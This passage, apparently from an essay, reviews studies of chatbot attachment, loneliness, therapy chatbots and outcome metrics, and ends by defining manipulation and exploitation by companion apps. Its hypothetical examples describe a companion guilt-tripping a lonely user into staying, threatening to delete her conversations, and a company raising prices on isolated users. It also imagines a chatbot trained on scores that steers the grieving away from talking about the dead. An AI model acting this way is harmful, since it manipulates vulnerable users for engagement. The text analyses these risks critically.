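So the evidence doesn't support describing most users as addicted. But the lack of good studies doesn't show that serious cases are rare. If only one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's billion users had lost control of their use, that would be 100,000 people.

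### When strong attachment is healthy

In psychology, attachment is a normal part of life. An attachment figure, such as a parent or partner, serves as a safe haven that comforts someone in distress and a secure base that gives them the confidence to go out and do things. According to *Human-AI attachment*, people seek the company of their attachment figures and feel distressed when separated from them. Separation distress is therefore part of healthy bonds as well as unhealthy ones.

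Whether software can be an attachment figure is disputed. De Freitas thinks companion products qualify, and Harvard's D3 Institute quotes his view that they "even arguably exceed human partners in certain respects." They are always available and affirm the user with little risk of rejection, which are the qualities of a safe haven. Judging whether a chatbot is also a secure base would require knowing whether, for example, a user feels more able to ring her sister after chatting with it. Kirk's weekly questions covered sadness, reliance, disclosure and feeling understood, but not whether the chatbot made people more confident with others.

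Distress at losing a product is hard to interpret for the same reason. When Replika removed erotic role play, users described grief, anger and loss, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. But *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a support service, and also a consumer protection issue. People also grieve when a dog dies or a trusted therapist retires, and their grief isn't treated as evidence of addiction.

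*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, proposes looking at how people cope when a particular AI relationship changes. It suggests that a strong bond can support someone's life, and becomes a concern when they repeatedly struggle to adapt and their daily life suffers. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established disorder. The second condition is essential because most people would struggle to adapt to losing a spouse, and that doesn't make their marriages any less healthy.

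The editorial also describes a 15-item scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. The scale measures emotional closeness to an AI separately from social substitution, or turning to the AI in place of people. Someone could be very fond of a chatbot and still see her friends as much as before, and a single score that combined closeness and substitution would make her look worse off than she is.

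Relying heavily on something can be fine if it works. A woman who depends on her hearing aid would be upset to lose it, but it helps her talk to people. A chatbot is a little like the hearing aid if it calms a user enough to sleep and she can happily leave it behind for a weekend at her sister's. If she cancels the weekend because she can't face two nights without it, the attachment is doing her some harm, even if she still enjoys every conversation.

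## Pleasant conversations and lasting loneliness

Ratings and return visits show that many people enjoy talking to chatbots. Different studies are needed to test whether those people become less lonely, and the results have depended heavily on when researchers asked. Right after a conversation, chatbots did about as well as people at reducing loneliness. Weeks or months later, they mostly made no measurable difference, and in the largest experiment they left people lonelier.

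### What loneliness questionnaires measure

To Vima's account of Julian De Freitas's experiments defines loneliness as the feeling of having less social connection than one wants. This differs from being alone, so a student in a crowded hall of residence can still be lonely. Some researchers therefore record how much contact people have with others as well as how lonely they feel.

The longer experiments mostly use versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used the full version, which has 20 statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone". People score each statement from 0 (never) to 3 (often), so totals run from 0 to 60. A short version has three questions about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated.

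These questions concern a person's life as a whole, and a pleasant fifteen-minute conversation won't change whether she is close to anyone. To study a single conversation, researchers ask how lonely someone feels at that moment. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of different types of AI companion users, calls this "state loneliness".

A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over time. Suppose the woman who writes to ChatGPT at nine each evening would rate her loneliness at 60 out of 100 when she sits down. The conversation lowers it to 50, but by the next evening it is back at 60. After four weeks, she has had 28 evenings of relief and is as lonely as before. Now suppose she also sees a little less of other people, and her score at nine o'clock rises by 0.1 a day. After four weeks it will be almost 63, although each conversation still lowers it by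 ten points. A company that surveyed her after every conversation would record 28 successes even though she had become lonelier.

### Relief within minutes

The best evidence for companion products comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024). They first looked at user reviews of companion apps, which suggested that the apps eased loneliness. In one experiment, people then spent 15 minutes with an AI companion, with another person, or on some other activity such as watching YouTube videos. The companion relieved loneliness as much as talking to a person did, and more than the other activities. In another experiment, people used a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session.

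According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers also compared chatbot versions and found that the relief from loneliness depended most on whether the chatbot made people feel heard. This fits Yin's finding that AI and human replies, when accurately labelled, made people feel heard about equally well.

But a brief chat shows little of what another person can offer, because acquaintances become useful over time. The To Vima account says that the apps work well for people trying to beat loneliness, but concedes that it was too early to know whether they would isolate users from real relationships.

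*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults, a group with more to gain, talked to an AI chatbot. The programme reported a decline in loneliness. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, said that a chatbot would not replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing." That seems right, but the decline is hard to interpret without a similar group that didn't use the chatbot. People are likely to join such a programme when they are lonelier than usual, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway.

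### A stranger, a chatbot and a journal

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared messaging a chatbot with messaging a person over two weeks. They randomly divided 296 first-semester university students into three groups. Each student in the first group texted a randomly chosen first-semester student. Those in the second messaged a chatbot on the chat app Discord, and those in the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. 404 Media reports that the researchers told the chatbot to "listen actively and show empathy" and to act as a supportive friend. Students in both messaging groups sent eight to ten messages a day.

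The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other, and by about 2% among both those who used a chatbot and those who kept a journal. Only the fall in the first group was statistically significant.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, even though it eased loneliness less. But students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suspects that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. Giving support is the half of relatedness that Shi thought companions leave out. The experiment didn't vary how much support students could give, though, and other explanations are just as plausible. A fellow student can become a friend or suggest lunch, and talking to one shows that somebody else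 is finding the first term hard.

Li's team warned against reading too much into the result. They detected no harm from the chatbot, and it seemed to ease bad moods, which is roughly what one would expect from De Freitas's experiments.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that after the two weeks, the students who had been texting each other were the most likely to continue, followed by chatbot users and then journal writers. Return visits were therefore a fair guide to which activity helped most, but they would have made the chatbot look better than the journal, which did just as much for loneliness.

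Guingrich and Graziano's experiment lasted a week longer and used an actual companion product. They asked 183 adults recruited in the United States to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes whether people feel they belong in their community.

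This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. With about 78 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so companion chatbots could have made people noticeably more or less lonely without the researchers being able to tell.

Two of their other results are more informative. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group expressed more need for company, support and someone to talk to "right now" than the word-game group did (1.95 against 1.46 on day 7, on a five-point scale). If the conversations had been meeting that need, one would expect the Replika group to express less of it. But the gap had closed by day 21, and the earlier difference may just reflect that talking to a companion reminds people of company and playing a word game doesn't.

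The other result is that people who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But they scored no better on the social health questionnaire. When a company asks users whether its chatbot has improved their lives, their answers probably partly reflect how they feel about the chatbot.

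### Heavy users and lonely users

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a larger experiment with ChatGPT, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

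Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent with others. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, had caused either change. They first reported that people who used voice ended up a little less lonely than people who typed. A later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of any assigned condition.

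In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This was true even after the researchers allowed for how lonely each person had been at the start.

Lonely people have more reason to use a chatbot, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Fang herself raised this issue in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. Controlling for loneliness at the start of a study solves only part of the problem, because loneliness can also change during the study. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and be lonelier by the fourth, even if ChatGPT has only helped.

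People randomly assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.35 minutes for people assigned to type. If longer conversations made people lonelier, the expressive-voice group should have finished the month lonelier, but the researchers detected no such difference. This test is weak, because about two extra minutes a day may be too little to matter and an expressive voice may have benefits of its own. But it gives some reason to think that loneliness increased use at least as much as use increased loneliness.

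OpenAI published a companion analysis at the same time. It used software to analyze almost 40 million ChatGPT conversations, according to The Star's *Generative AI* (2025). *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* explains that both studies used the same set of automatic classifiers to look for emotional content. An analysis of this size can establish what people talk about, but not whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

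The survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues also leaves cause and effect unclear. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that the users who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to confide in. Confiding normally brings people closer, and SmarterArticles concludes that this rule "inverts" with an AI companion. A survey can't support that conclusion, because a man with a failing marriage and no close friends has a lot to confide and low well-being regardless of how his chatbot affects him.

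Zhang called AI companionship a "social snack", or even junk food. The worry, as PhillyVoice describes it, is that lonely people turn to AI companions, lose some contact with other people as a result, and become even lonelier.

Folk and Dunn looked for this loop in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), surveying the same 2,149 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. PsyPost reports that lonelier people tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and that people who used them more for company tended to be lonelier four months later. This evidence suggests that both answers to Fang's question are partly right.

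A shared cause could still produce the pattern. The researchers checked one candidate, breakups. People who had been through one felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, so breakups don't explain the link. On a broader measure of social connection, however, feeling disconnected preceded heavier chatbot use, but heavier use did not precede feeling more disconnected. Folk and Dunn had not planned these analyses as a test of one prediction, and they urge caution about drawing strong conclusions.

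### A month of personal conversations in France

Random assignment is the best way to find out what the conversations themselves do. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) used it on a much larger scale than anyone before them. They randomly chose half of 12,365 French adults and instructed them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. These participants could use ChatGPT, the French company Mistral's chatbot or any other tool, and talk about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries. The other half carried on as usual. Because the groups were random, people who were already lonely should have been equally common in both.

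*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), a research plan, set out opposite predictions before the main experiment. Talking to an AI might help people put their worries into words and cope better, which would leave them less lonely and more willing to see others. Or it might keep their attention on their problems and replace some of their contact with people.

The results fit the second prediction. Compared with people who carried on as usual, those who held the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood. They ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they enjoyed the conversations, and on average they rated their personal conversations with AI as more pleasant than the other group rated theirs.

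A chatbot company could have run much the same experiment as an A/B test, sending half its users a daily prompt to talk about how they were feeling. Use would go up, as it did in France, and users would say that they liked the conversations. The prompt would succeed on both engagement and approval, and the company would probably send it to everyone without knowing from its logs whether users were eating dinner with other people.

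#### How large the effect might be

Fréget and colleagues planned for 8,000 people to complete the experiment, enough to detect a difference as small as about 0.06 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who had talked to an AI would be lonelier than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52 times in 100. This experiment found an effect and smaller ones, such as Guingrich and Graziano's, did not, but these results don't contradict each other. Guingrich and Graziano's experiment was too small to detect even an effect several times as large.

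The comparison also understates the effect on people who followed the instructions. The researchers compared everyone they had asked to hold the conversations, including people who ignored the request, with everyone they hadn't asked. Leaving out the people who ignored it would have biased the comparison, because those who comply are unlikely to be typical, but including them lowers the average effect. If only half of those asked had changed their behaviour, an average effect of 0.06 would mean an effect of about 0.12 on those who did.

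A small average effect could matter a good deal across a billion users, but it would be a poor reason for any one person to stop doing something she finds helpful.

#### Why pleasant conversations might leave people lonelier

One brief conversation a day takes little time, so lost time can hardly explain the extra dinners alone. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. Experiments on sycophancy make this plausible. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a quarrel with a chatbot that took their side became less willing to make up. Someone can feel much better after such a conversation and still not call the person they quarrelled with. However, the French researchers never saw what anyone wrote, so they could not check whether conversations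 about quarrels had this effect.

Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, gave Osmonbekov a different explanation. He thinks that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person, and so creates no meaningful connection. That would explain why the conversations didn't make people less lonely, but not why the people who had them ended up lonelier than those given no task, unless the chatbot also made the lack of a real listener more obvious.

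The daily task may also have contributed, since thinking about one's feelings every day for a month could make some people lonelier even without an AI. The experiment had no diary-keeping group to test this. In Li's experiment, the diary and the chatbot did equally well, so the difference between them may be slight. It would be useful to know how much the chatbot itself contributes, because a company can change how its chatbot responds to introspection but can't do much about the effects of introspection itself.

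Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who believes it is sad to confide in a machine may report feeling lonelier after doing it for a month. The number of dinners eaten alone is harder to explain this way, since participants counted the dinners instead of rating a feeling. With so many outcomes measured, a few might also have been bad by chance, but the plan included a statistical correction for this, and the results were consistently worse across the different types of outcome.

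Together, these findings are the best available evidence on whether regular personal conversations with an AI relieve loneliness in ordinary adults. On average, the conversations did not relieve loneliness in people who started having them because a researcher asked. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

### Why the results differ

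Four of these studies randomly assigned people either to a chatbot or to something else, which makes them the easiest to compare.

| Experiment | Chatbot use | Compared with | Loneliness among chatbot users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | One 15-minute session | A person, or another activity | Fell as much as with a person |
| Li and colleagues | Every day for two weeks | A fellow student, or a journal | Fell less than with a student, and as much as with a journal |
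| Guingrich and Graziano | Ten minutes a day for three weeks | Word games | No detectable difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | A personal conversation a day for four weeks | Life as usual | Rose |

The results in the top and bottom rows can both be right, even though they look like opposites. De Freitas measured how people felt right after using the chatbot, while Fréget measured how their lives were going a month later. A woman whose loneliness falls by ten points during each nightly chat but rises overall by a tenth of a point per day would contribute to both results. De Freitas's week of daily sessions doesn't rule out this pattern, because the woman would still report relief after each session.

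The comparison group accounts for some of the rest. If Li had studied only the chatbot users, the 2% fall might have looked like a modest success. But students who wrote a sentence a day in a journal did as well, and the students may have been settling in anyway. A chatbot that does better than a dull fifteen minutes may still do worse than the ordinary evening it interrupts. Kirk's month-long trial compared friendly chatbots with cold ones, so it would have missed any harm common to both.

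Whether people chose to use the chatbot also matters. People who open ChatGPT after a bad day already have something on their minds and may feel calmer afterward, whereas people told to have a personal conversation on a good day have to find something to be unhappy about. The French experiment may therefore exaggerate the harm to people who turn to a chatbot only when they want to. Studies of voluntary use, such as Fang's findings on heavy users and Folk and Dunn's year of surveys, avoid this problem but can't easily separate the chatbot's effects from those of the troubles that led people to it. The results still carry some weight together because they point in the same direction, and a single mistake is unlikely to explain them all.

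The average may also hide large differences between people. If a fifth of users became less lonely by 0.2 standard deviations and everyone else became lonelier by 0.1, average loneliness would still rise slightly. *Self-Expansion Through AI* notes that earlier research found that effects vary with age, attachment style and how people use a companion. It describes companions as very useful for isolated people in the moment, but warns that heavy, emotionally dependent use can deepen loneliness, particularly in people with little human support. The people companions help in the moment may often be the same people who are most at risk of becoming lonelier.

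How much someone uses a chatbot is a poor guide to which group they are in. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which deeply involved players, who might look like problem cases, fared better than lonely casual players. Heavy chatbot users who find their conversations meaningful might likewise do better than people who start talking to a chatbot for lack of anything else. Guingrich and Graziano's results give reason to doubt users' own accounts, since the people who reported the greatest benefits to their relationships did not have better social health.

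A chatbot's effect on loneliness probably depends most on how much company a person stands to lose by using it. The average French adult could lose dinners with other people, and Li's students could lose chances to make friends on campus. Many of the older adults in New York may have had much less company to lose, so a chatbot could have eased their loneliness even if it would worsen most people's. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare people who were lonely at the start with those who weren't, and people living as couples with single people. For someone housebound, though, life as usual is easy to improve on. A better trial would give half of a group of isolated people a chatbot and the other half regular phone calls from a volunteer, then ask both groups how lonely they were six months later.

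## When the target is a result and not engagement

A company that took these findings seriously might target a result instead of engagement. It could train its chatbot to finish users' tasks, lower their scores on a symptom questionnaire or raise their scores on a wellbeing one. Any of these targets would weaken one bad incentive, because a chatbot rewarded for solving a problem gets little extra reward for keeping the user talking afterwards. But the result can improve while the user's emotional need goes unmet, and sometimes the same change causes both.

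### Finishing the task

There is evidence that targeting task completion has a social downside, even though it looks like the safest target because most people use assistants to get things done. The best evidence comes from the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which 625 Americans temporarily gave up AI assistants. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it mostly for productivity.

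The researchers randomly assigned participants to give up AI for either fourteen days or one. The one-day group was the control. Having it abstain too made the two groups' experiences more alike, so that people would be less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent when they were supposed to be abstaining.

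| Outcome | Fourteen days compared with one, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after they ended | −0.16 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 |

The effect on loneliness was small. Mood, general wellbeing and the time people spent working did not change detectably. The researchers did not report how much people got done in that time.

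Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to displacement, in which asking an AI assistant replaces talking to a colleague. Suppose a new employee wants to know how to claim a train fare. An AI assistant tells him in ten seconds. Without it, he would have asked the woman at the next desk, who would have spent a minute explaining and then asked how he was settling in. Earlier research has found that even trivial exchanges add to people's sense of belonging. The woman loses the exchange too, whether or not she uses AI herself.

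Those who gave up AI saw more people, and the gap between the groups widened over the fortnight. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked an assistant. The opposite result was quite possible, since AI might save people time that they then spend with friends.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Only 7.7% of the written answers from the fourteen-day group mentioned going to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. The heaviest users also didn't benefit most from stopping, which they should have if each question put to AI replaced a conversation with a person. However, people who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit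 more.

The effect could be partly an artefact. Participants knew how long they had abstained, and someone who has gone without AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to people. But in that case they would probably have reported better moods too. More people also dropped out of the one-day group than the fourteen-day group (26% against 14%), though the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Everyone in the study was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably excluded the people who rely on AI most.

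Two weeks after the trial, the people who had abstained for longer also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Competence and autonomy are the other two needs in self-determination theory. These differences were not present when the trial ended, so they may be due to chance, but they fit the worry that a tool can finish someone's work while leaving her feeling less able to do it.

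A company that measured only completed tasks would have no reason to notice any of this. As its assistant improved, its users would have fewer reasons to ask anyone else. That may often be a good trade, since the woman at the next desk has her own work to do and might give a wrong answer about expenses. But users don't knowingly make the trade, because each question seems too small to matter.

### Lowering a symptom score

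Therapy chatbots are designed for something closer to what a distressed person wants. Researchers usually judge them by questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the first trial of a therapy chatbot that generates its own replies. The trial had 106 participants, and symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those with depression.

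*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that compared a chatbot with group therapy. The researchers randomly divided 977 distressed Israeli students into three groups. One used Kai, a chatbot in WhatsApp or iMessage that combines open conversation with exercises from several kinds of therapy. The second attended a weekly 90-minute session in a group of about 20, led by a clinical psychologist. The third went on a waiting list. The table gives average scores before and after the 12 weeks. Lower is better for anxiety and depression, and higher is better for wellbeing.

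| Group | Anxiety (0–21) | Depression (0–27) | Wellbeing (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 7.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 6.7 | 54.9 → 61.4 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 → 8.7 | 8.2 → 7.9 | 52.4 → 53.1 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 → 8.7 | 7.9 → 8.9 | 53.0 → 50.4 |

The chatbot group finished about two points less anxious than the group therapy and waiting list groups, and the difference had barely shrunk three months later. More than half of that difference came from students in the other groups getting worse, so the chatbot seems to have protected students through a bad few months as much as it treated them. The chatbot group also did better on depression than the waiting list group, but not clearly better than the group therapy group.

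This is a good result for the chatbot, but it doesn't show that software is a better therapist than a psychologist with one patient. Students could use the chatbot at any hour, and it adapted to each of them, while the group met once a week and followed a shared plan. Other trials have had different results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies and finds a moderate fall in depression, but its eight studies of anxiety show essentially no effect.

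The sixteen questions about anxiety and depression don't cover whether the student has anyone to talk to. Shoshani and colleagues measured loneliness at the start to see who would benefit most, but did not report whether it changed. Lonelier students wrote about twice as much to the chatbot as the least lonely did, and their anxiety fell more. The reported results don't show whether their number of friends changed during the trial.

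Group therapy may have helped people in ways the scales didn't capture. Members said that being in a supportive group made them feel less isolated and made their troubles seem more normal, but after twelve evening sessions, their results on the anxiety scale looked the same as those of people who had spent twelve weeks on a waiting list.

A company that wants lower anxiety scores might still reasonably try to increase engagement, because students who sent the chatbot more messages had better scores at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the students chose how much to write, and people are probably more likely to keep doing the exercises if they help, so the messages may be a result of the improvement. Kai already sends automatic reminders. Fang's ChatGPT trial found that heavier users finished lonelier, which is a reason to check whether more messages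 help before sending more reminders.

### A widower and his score

Suppose a man whose wife died in the spring writes to a therapy chatbot most nights. The company trains it to lower the PHQ-9 scores that users report every other Sunday. One night he writes that he has found her reading glasses in his coat pocket.

The chatbot could ask about her. He would probably tell it that she lost her glasses everywhere and once found a pair in the freezer, and he might cry and sleep badly. Or it could lead him through a breathing exercise and suggest putting the glasses in a drawer until he feels stronger. Low mood, poor sleep and poor appetite all raise a PHQ-9 score. If people like him averaged 14 on the next questionnaire after the first kind of reply and 12 after the second, training would favour the breathing exercise. Over thousands of bereaved users, the chatbot would learn to steer people away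 from talking about the dead.

The grieving man wanted someone to listen, but the chatbot treated his grief as a symptom and suggested a breathing exercise. That was still a reasonable reply. He may have needed sleep that night more than he needed to talk, and some people get stuck in a grief that treatment can ease.

Measuring later would solve part of the problem. If people who talk about the person they lost are doing better a year on, a company that waited a year for its scores would train its chatbot to listen. But if both kinds of reply led to an average score of 5 by then, they would count as equally good, even though one man had spent the year telling stories about his wife and another had learned to avoid the subject.

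It might be even better for him to call his daughter and tell her the story about the freezer, since she has lost her mother and would probably like to hear it. Training the chatbot on his score would teach it to suggest this only if such calls tended to improve people's answers about sleep, appetite and the rest.

### Raising a wellbeing score

Measuring wellbeing seems to address the complaint that symptom scales are too narrow. Symptom scores can improve while wellbeing scores barely change. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of earlier reviews, cites an analysis in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.61 standard deviations but had little or no effect on overall wellbeing.

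Shoshani's trial used the WHO-5, a questionnaire about how often in the past two weeks someone has felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found daily life interesting. Each answer scores from 0 to 5, and the total is multiplied by 4 to give a score out of 100. If a woman starts to feel calmer and sleep better, and each of those two answers goes up by one point, her score rises by 8, which is more than the chatbot group's average gain of 6.5. If she has also stopped seeing her friends on Fridays, her score will reflect that only if it makes her less cheerful or less interested in life.

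In Zhao's trial, loneliness and contact with people changed, but general wellbeing did not detectably change, even at the follow-up. A company that relied on general wellbeing would have concluded that its assistant had no effect on people's lives. A reasonable defense of wellbeing scores is that if friends matter to a user, losing them will eventually make her less cheerful. The French experiment gives this argument some support, since people there became both lonelier and less satisfied with their lives within a month.

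Broad scores also let gains in one part of life make up for losses in another. That is part of their purpose, but it means whoever writes the questionnaire decides how much sleep an evening with friends is worth. Wellbeing scores are also subject to Goodhart's law, so they can become less reliable as measures once they are used as targets.

### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how such scores can affect people. A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than anything else they cared about, and they had no similar device to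 measure art or friendship.

Value capture happens when a person whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming, takes a simpler version from their surroundings, usually a number, adopts it unchanged, and lets it dominate their decisions. Nguyen says "the simplified version takes over" in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

A person can use a number without being captured by it. She might aim for 10,000 steps a day, then drop the target if she doesn't feel better after a few months, because she still judges it by what she wants from exercise. A captured person may not change what she says she values. In what Nguyen calls "application capture", she still says she walks for her health but judges every week by her step count.

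Mood tracking could work in the same way. Kai, for example, asks users about their mood every day and sends them weekly summaries of how their symptoms have changed. Suppose a woman starts tracking her mood to understand why she feels low. The chart shows that her mood drops every Thursday, when she visits her father in a care home. She might then start taking a friend along. But if her goal has become to raise the line on the chart, the obvious solution is to visit him less often. This risk is hypothetical, because Shoshani's trial did not test whether the summaries affected people this way.

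Companies can be captured too, but Nguyen distinguishes capture from ordinary pressure. When an American magazine began ranking law schools, many schools changed their priorities because applicants and donors followed the rankings, whether or not the schools' staff believed in them. Many students, however, came to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. Similarly, a therapy company might chase symptom scores because its customers pay for them, while its staff know what the scores leave out. The company becomes captured when its team compares two versions of the chatbot and assumes that the one with the lower average symptom score is kinder. Facebook's staff had a similar problem in 2020, when their "meaningful social interactions" metric was an obstacle to a change meant to improve the feed.

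Warnings about a measure's flaws may not stop people from treating it as a target. The United Nations publishes a ranking of countries by quality of life, and the committee behind it attached a long report on how crude the ranking was. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to climb the ranking, even though a higher place carried no reward.

If Nguyen is right about how large organisations use numbers, a better number wouldn't fully solve the problem either. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so it is easier for a distant government to use, but it is a worse guide to whether a family can eat. A PHQ-9 score is like an acre in that a company can use it to compare a million users, but someone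 who knows the widower is better placed to judge whether his bad week was a setback or the week he first talked about his wife.

Nguyen does not conclude that value capture is always wrong. People buy step counters because they want to be pushed to walk more, and some shared targets, such as vaccination rates, are worth the loss of detail. A person too depressed to know what she cares about may benefit from aiming for a lower depression score for a few months.

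### When a score is good enough

The strongest argument for measuring outcomes is that it protects patients from treatments they like but that don't work. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, patients waiting for talking therapy in London found the chatbot Wysa easy to use and valued its support. But their depression scores improved by about the same amount as those of patients who didn't have it, an average of 2.62 points compared with 2.59. The trial was small, with 76 people at the start and 46 at the end, so it could have missed a real benefit. Still, without the scores, the users' positive feedback would have looked like evidence that the chatbot treated depression.

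The same applies to human treatment, as the group therapy in Shoshani's trial shows. Of the students who attended, 91.1% said the sessions were helpful, yet their anxiety rose as much as that of the students on the waiting list. The sessions may still have helped them in some way, and their depression scores did improve relative to the waiting list. But a student who joined to worry less would want to know the anxiety result, which required comparing scores with a control group.

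A score is most trustworthy when it shows that a product has failed. If an app for anxiety doesn't reduce anxiety any more than a waiting list does, it has failed, however much people enjoy it. An improved score is weaker evidence of success, because something the scale leaves out may have got worse. It is weaker still if the product was trained to lower the score, since the training may have changed people's answers without helping them.

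How much a symptom score leaves out depends on why the person came. A student who can't sit through an exam without panicking mostly wants the panic to stop, and a drop in anxiety that lasts three months measures most of that. The widower wants someone to listen, which isn't on the questionnaire. His score is still useful as a warning, because a steady rise could mean he needs a doctor, but lowering it shouldn't be the aim of every conversation.

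Companies can also check for harm that the target score doesn't measure. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), Hull, Zhang and colleagues followed 299 adults who used a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI. They tracked loneliness and social interaction as well as symptoms. All three improved on average, but 57.2% of participants fell into a group whose symptoms did not respond. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the chatbot. Shoshani's trial did have control groups, and loneliness scores at the end would have shown whether sitting in a room with twenty other students helped in a way the chatbot did not.

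## When serving a need becomes exploiting it

A company may leave a need unmet because nobody measured it. It may also profit from the need, because lonely people have more reason than most to keep talking. Critics accuse some companion apps of manipulating lonely users to keep them using the product. That charge is hard to judge without a definition, because people use "manipulation" for everything from advertising to emotional blackmail.

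Suppose the woman who writes about her day every evening uses a companion app, and at half past ten she types that she is going to bed. The companion, or the company behind it, could respond with any of the following:

- Persuasion gives someone reasons that she can weigh. The companion might mention that she hasn't yet sent her sister the birthday message she was planning.
- Coercion makes refusing so costly that she has no reasonable choice. The companion might threaten to delete two years of conversations if she leaves.
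- Manipulation relies on neither good reasons nor that much force. The companion might reply that it will be miserable all night without her.
- Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's need or weakness. The company might double her subscription because its records show that she has nobody else to talk to.

Exploitation often involves manipulation, but it doesn't have to, since the company could announce the higher price honestly. Manipulation can also be well meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a man who manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He may be justified, and he isn't exploiting her.

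### Two accounts of manipulation

On one influential account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people imagine. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits an app that has tested hundreds of farewells and shows a new user whichever one kept other users longest. It doesn't fit a guilt trip as well, because the person usually notices. A looser account counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would make dressing up for a date manipulation.

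Joel Rudinow gave another account in 1978, defining manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. By that definition, guilt trips and nagging are manipulation whether or not anyone notices them. But a plea not to leave plays on kindness and politeness, which aren't exactly weaknesses.

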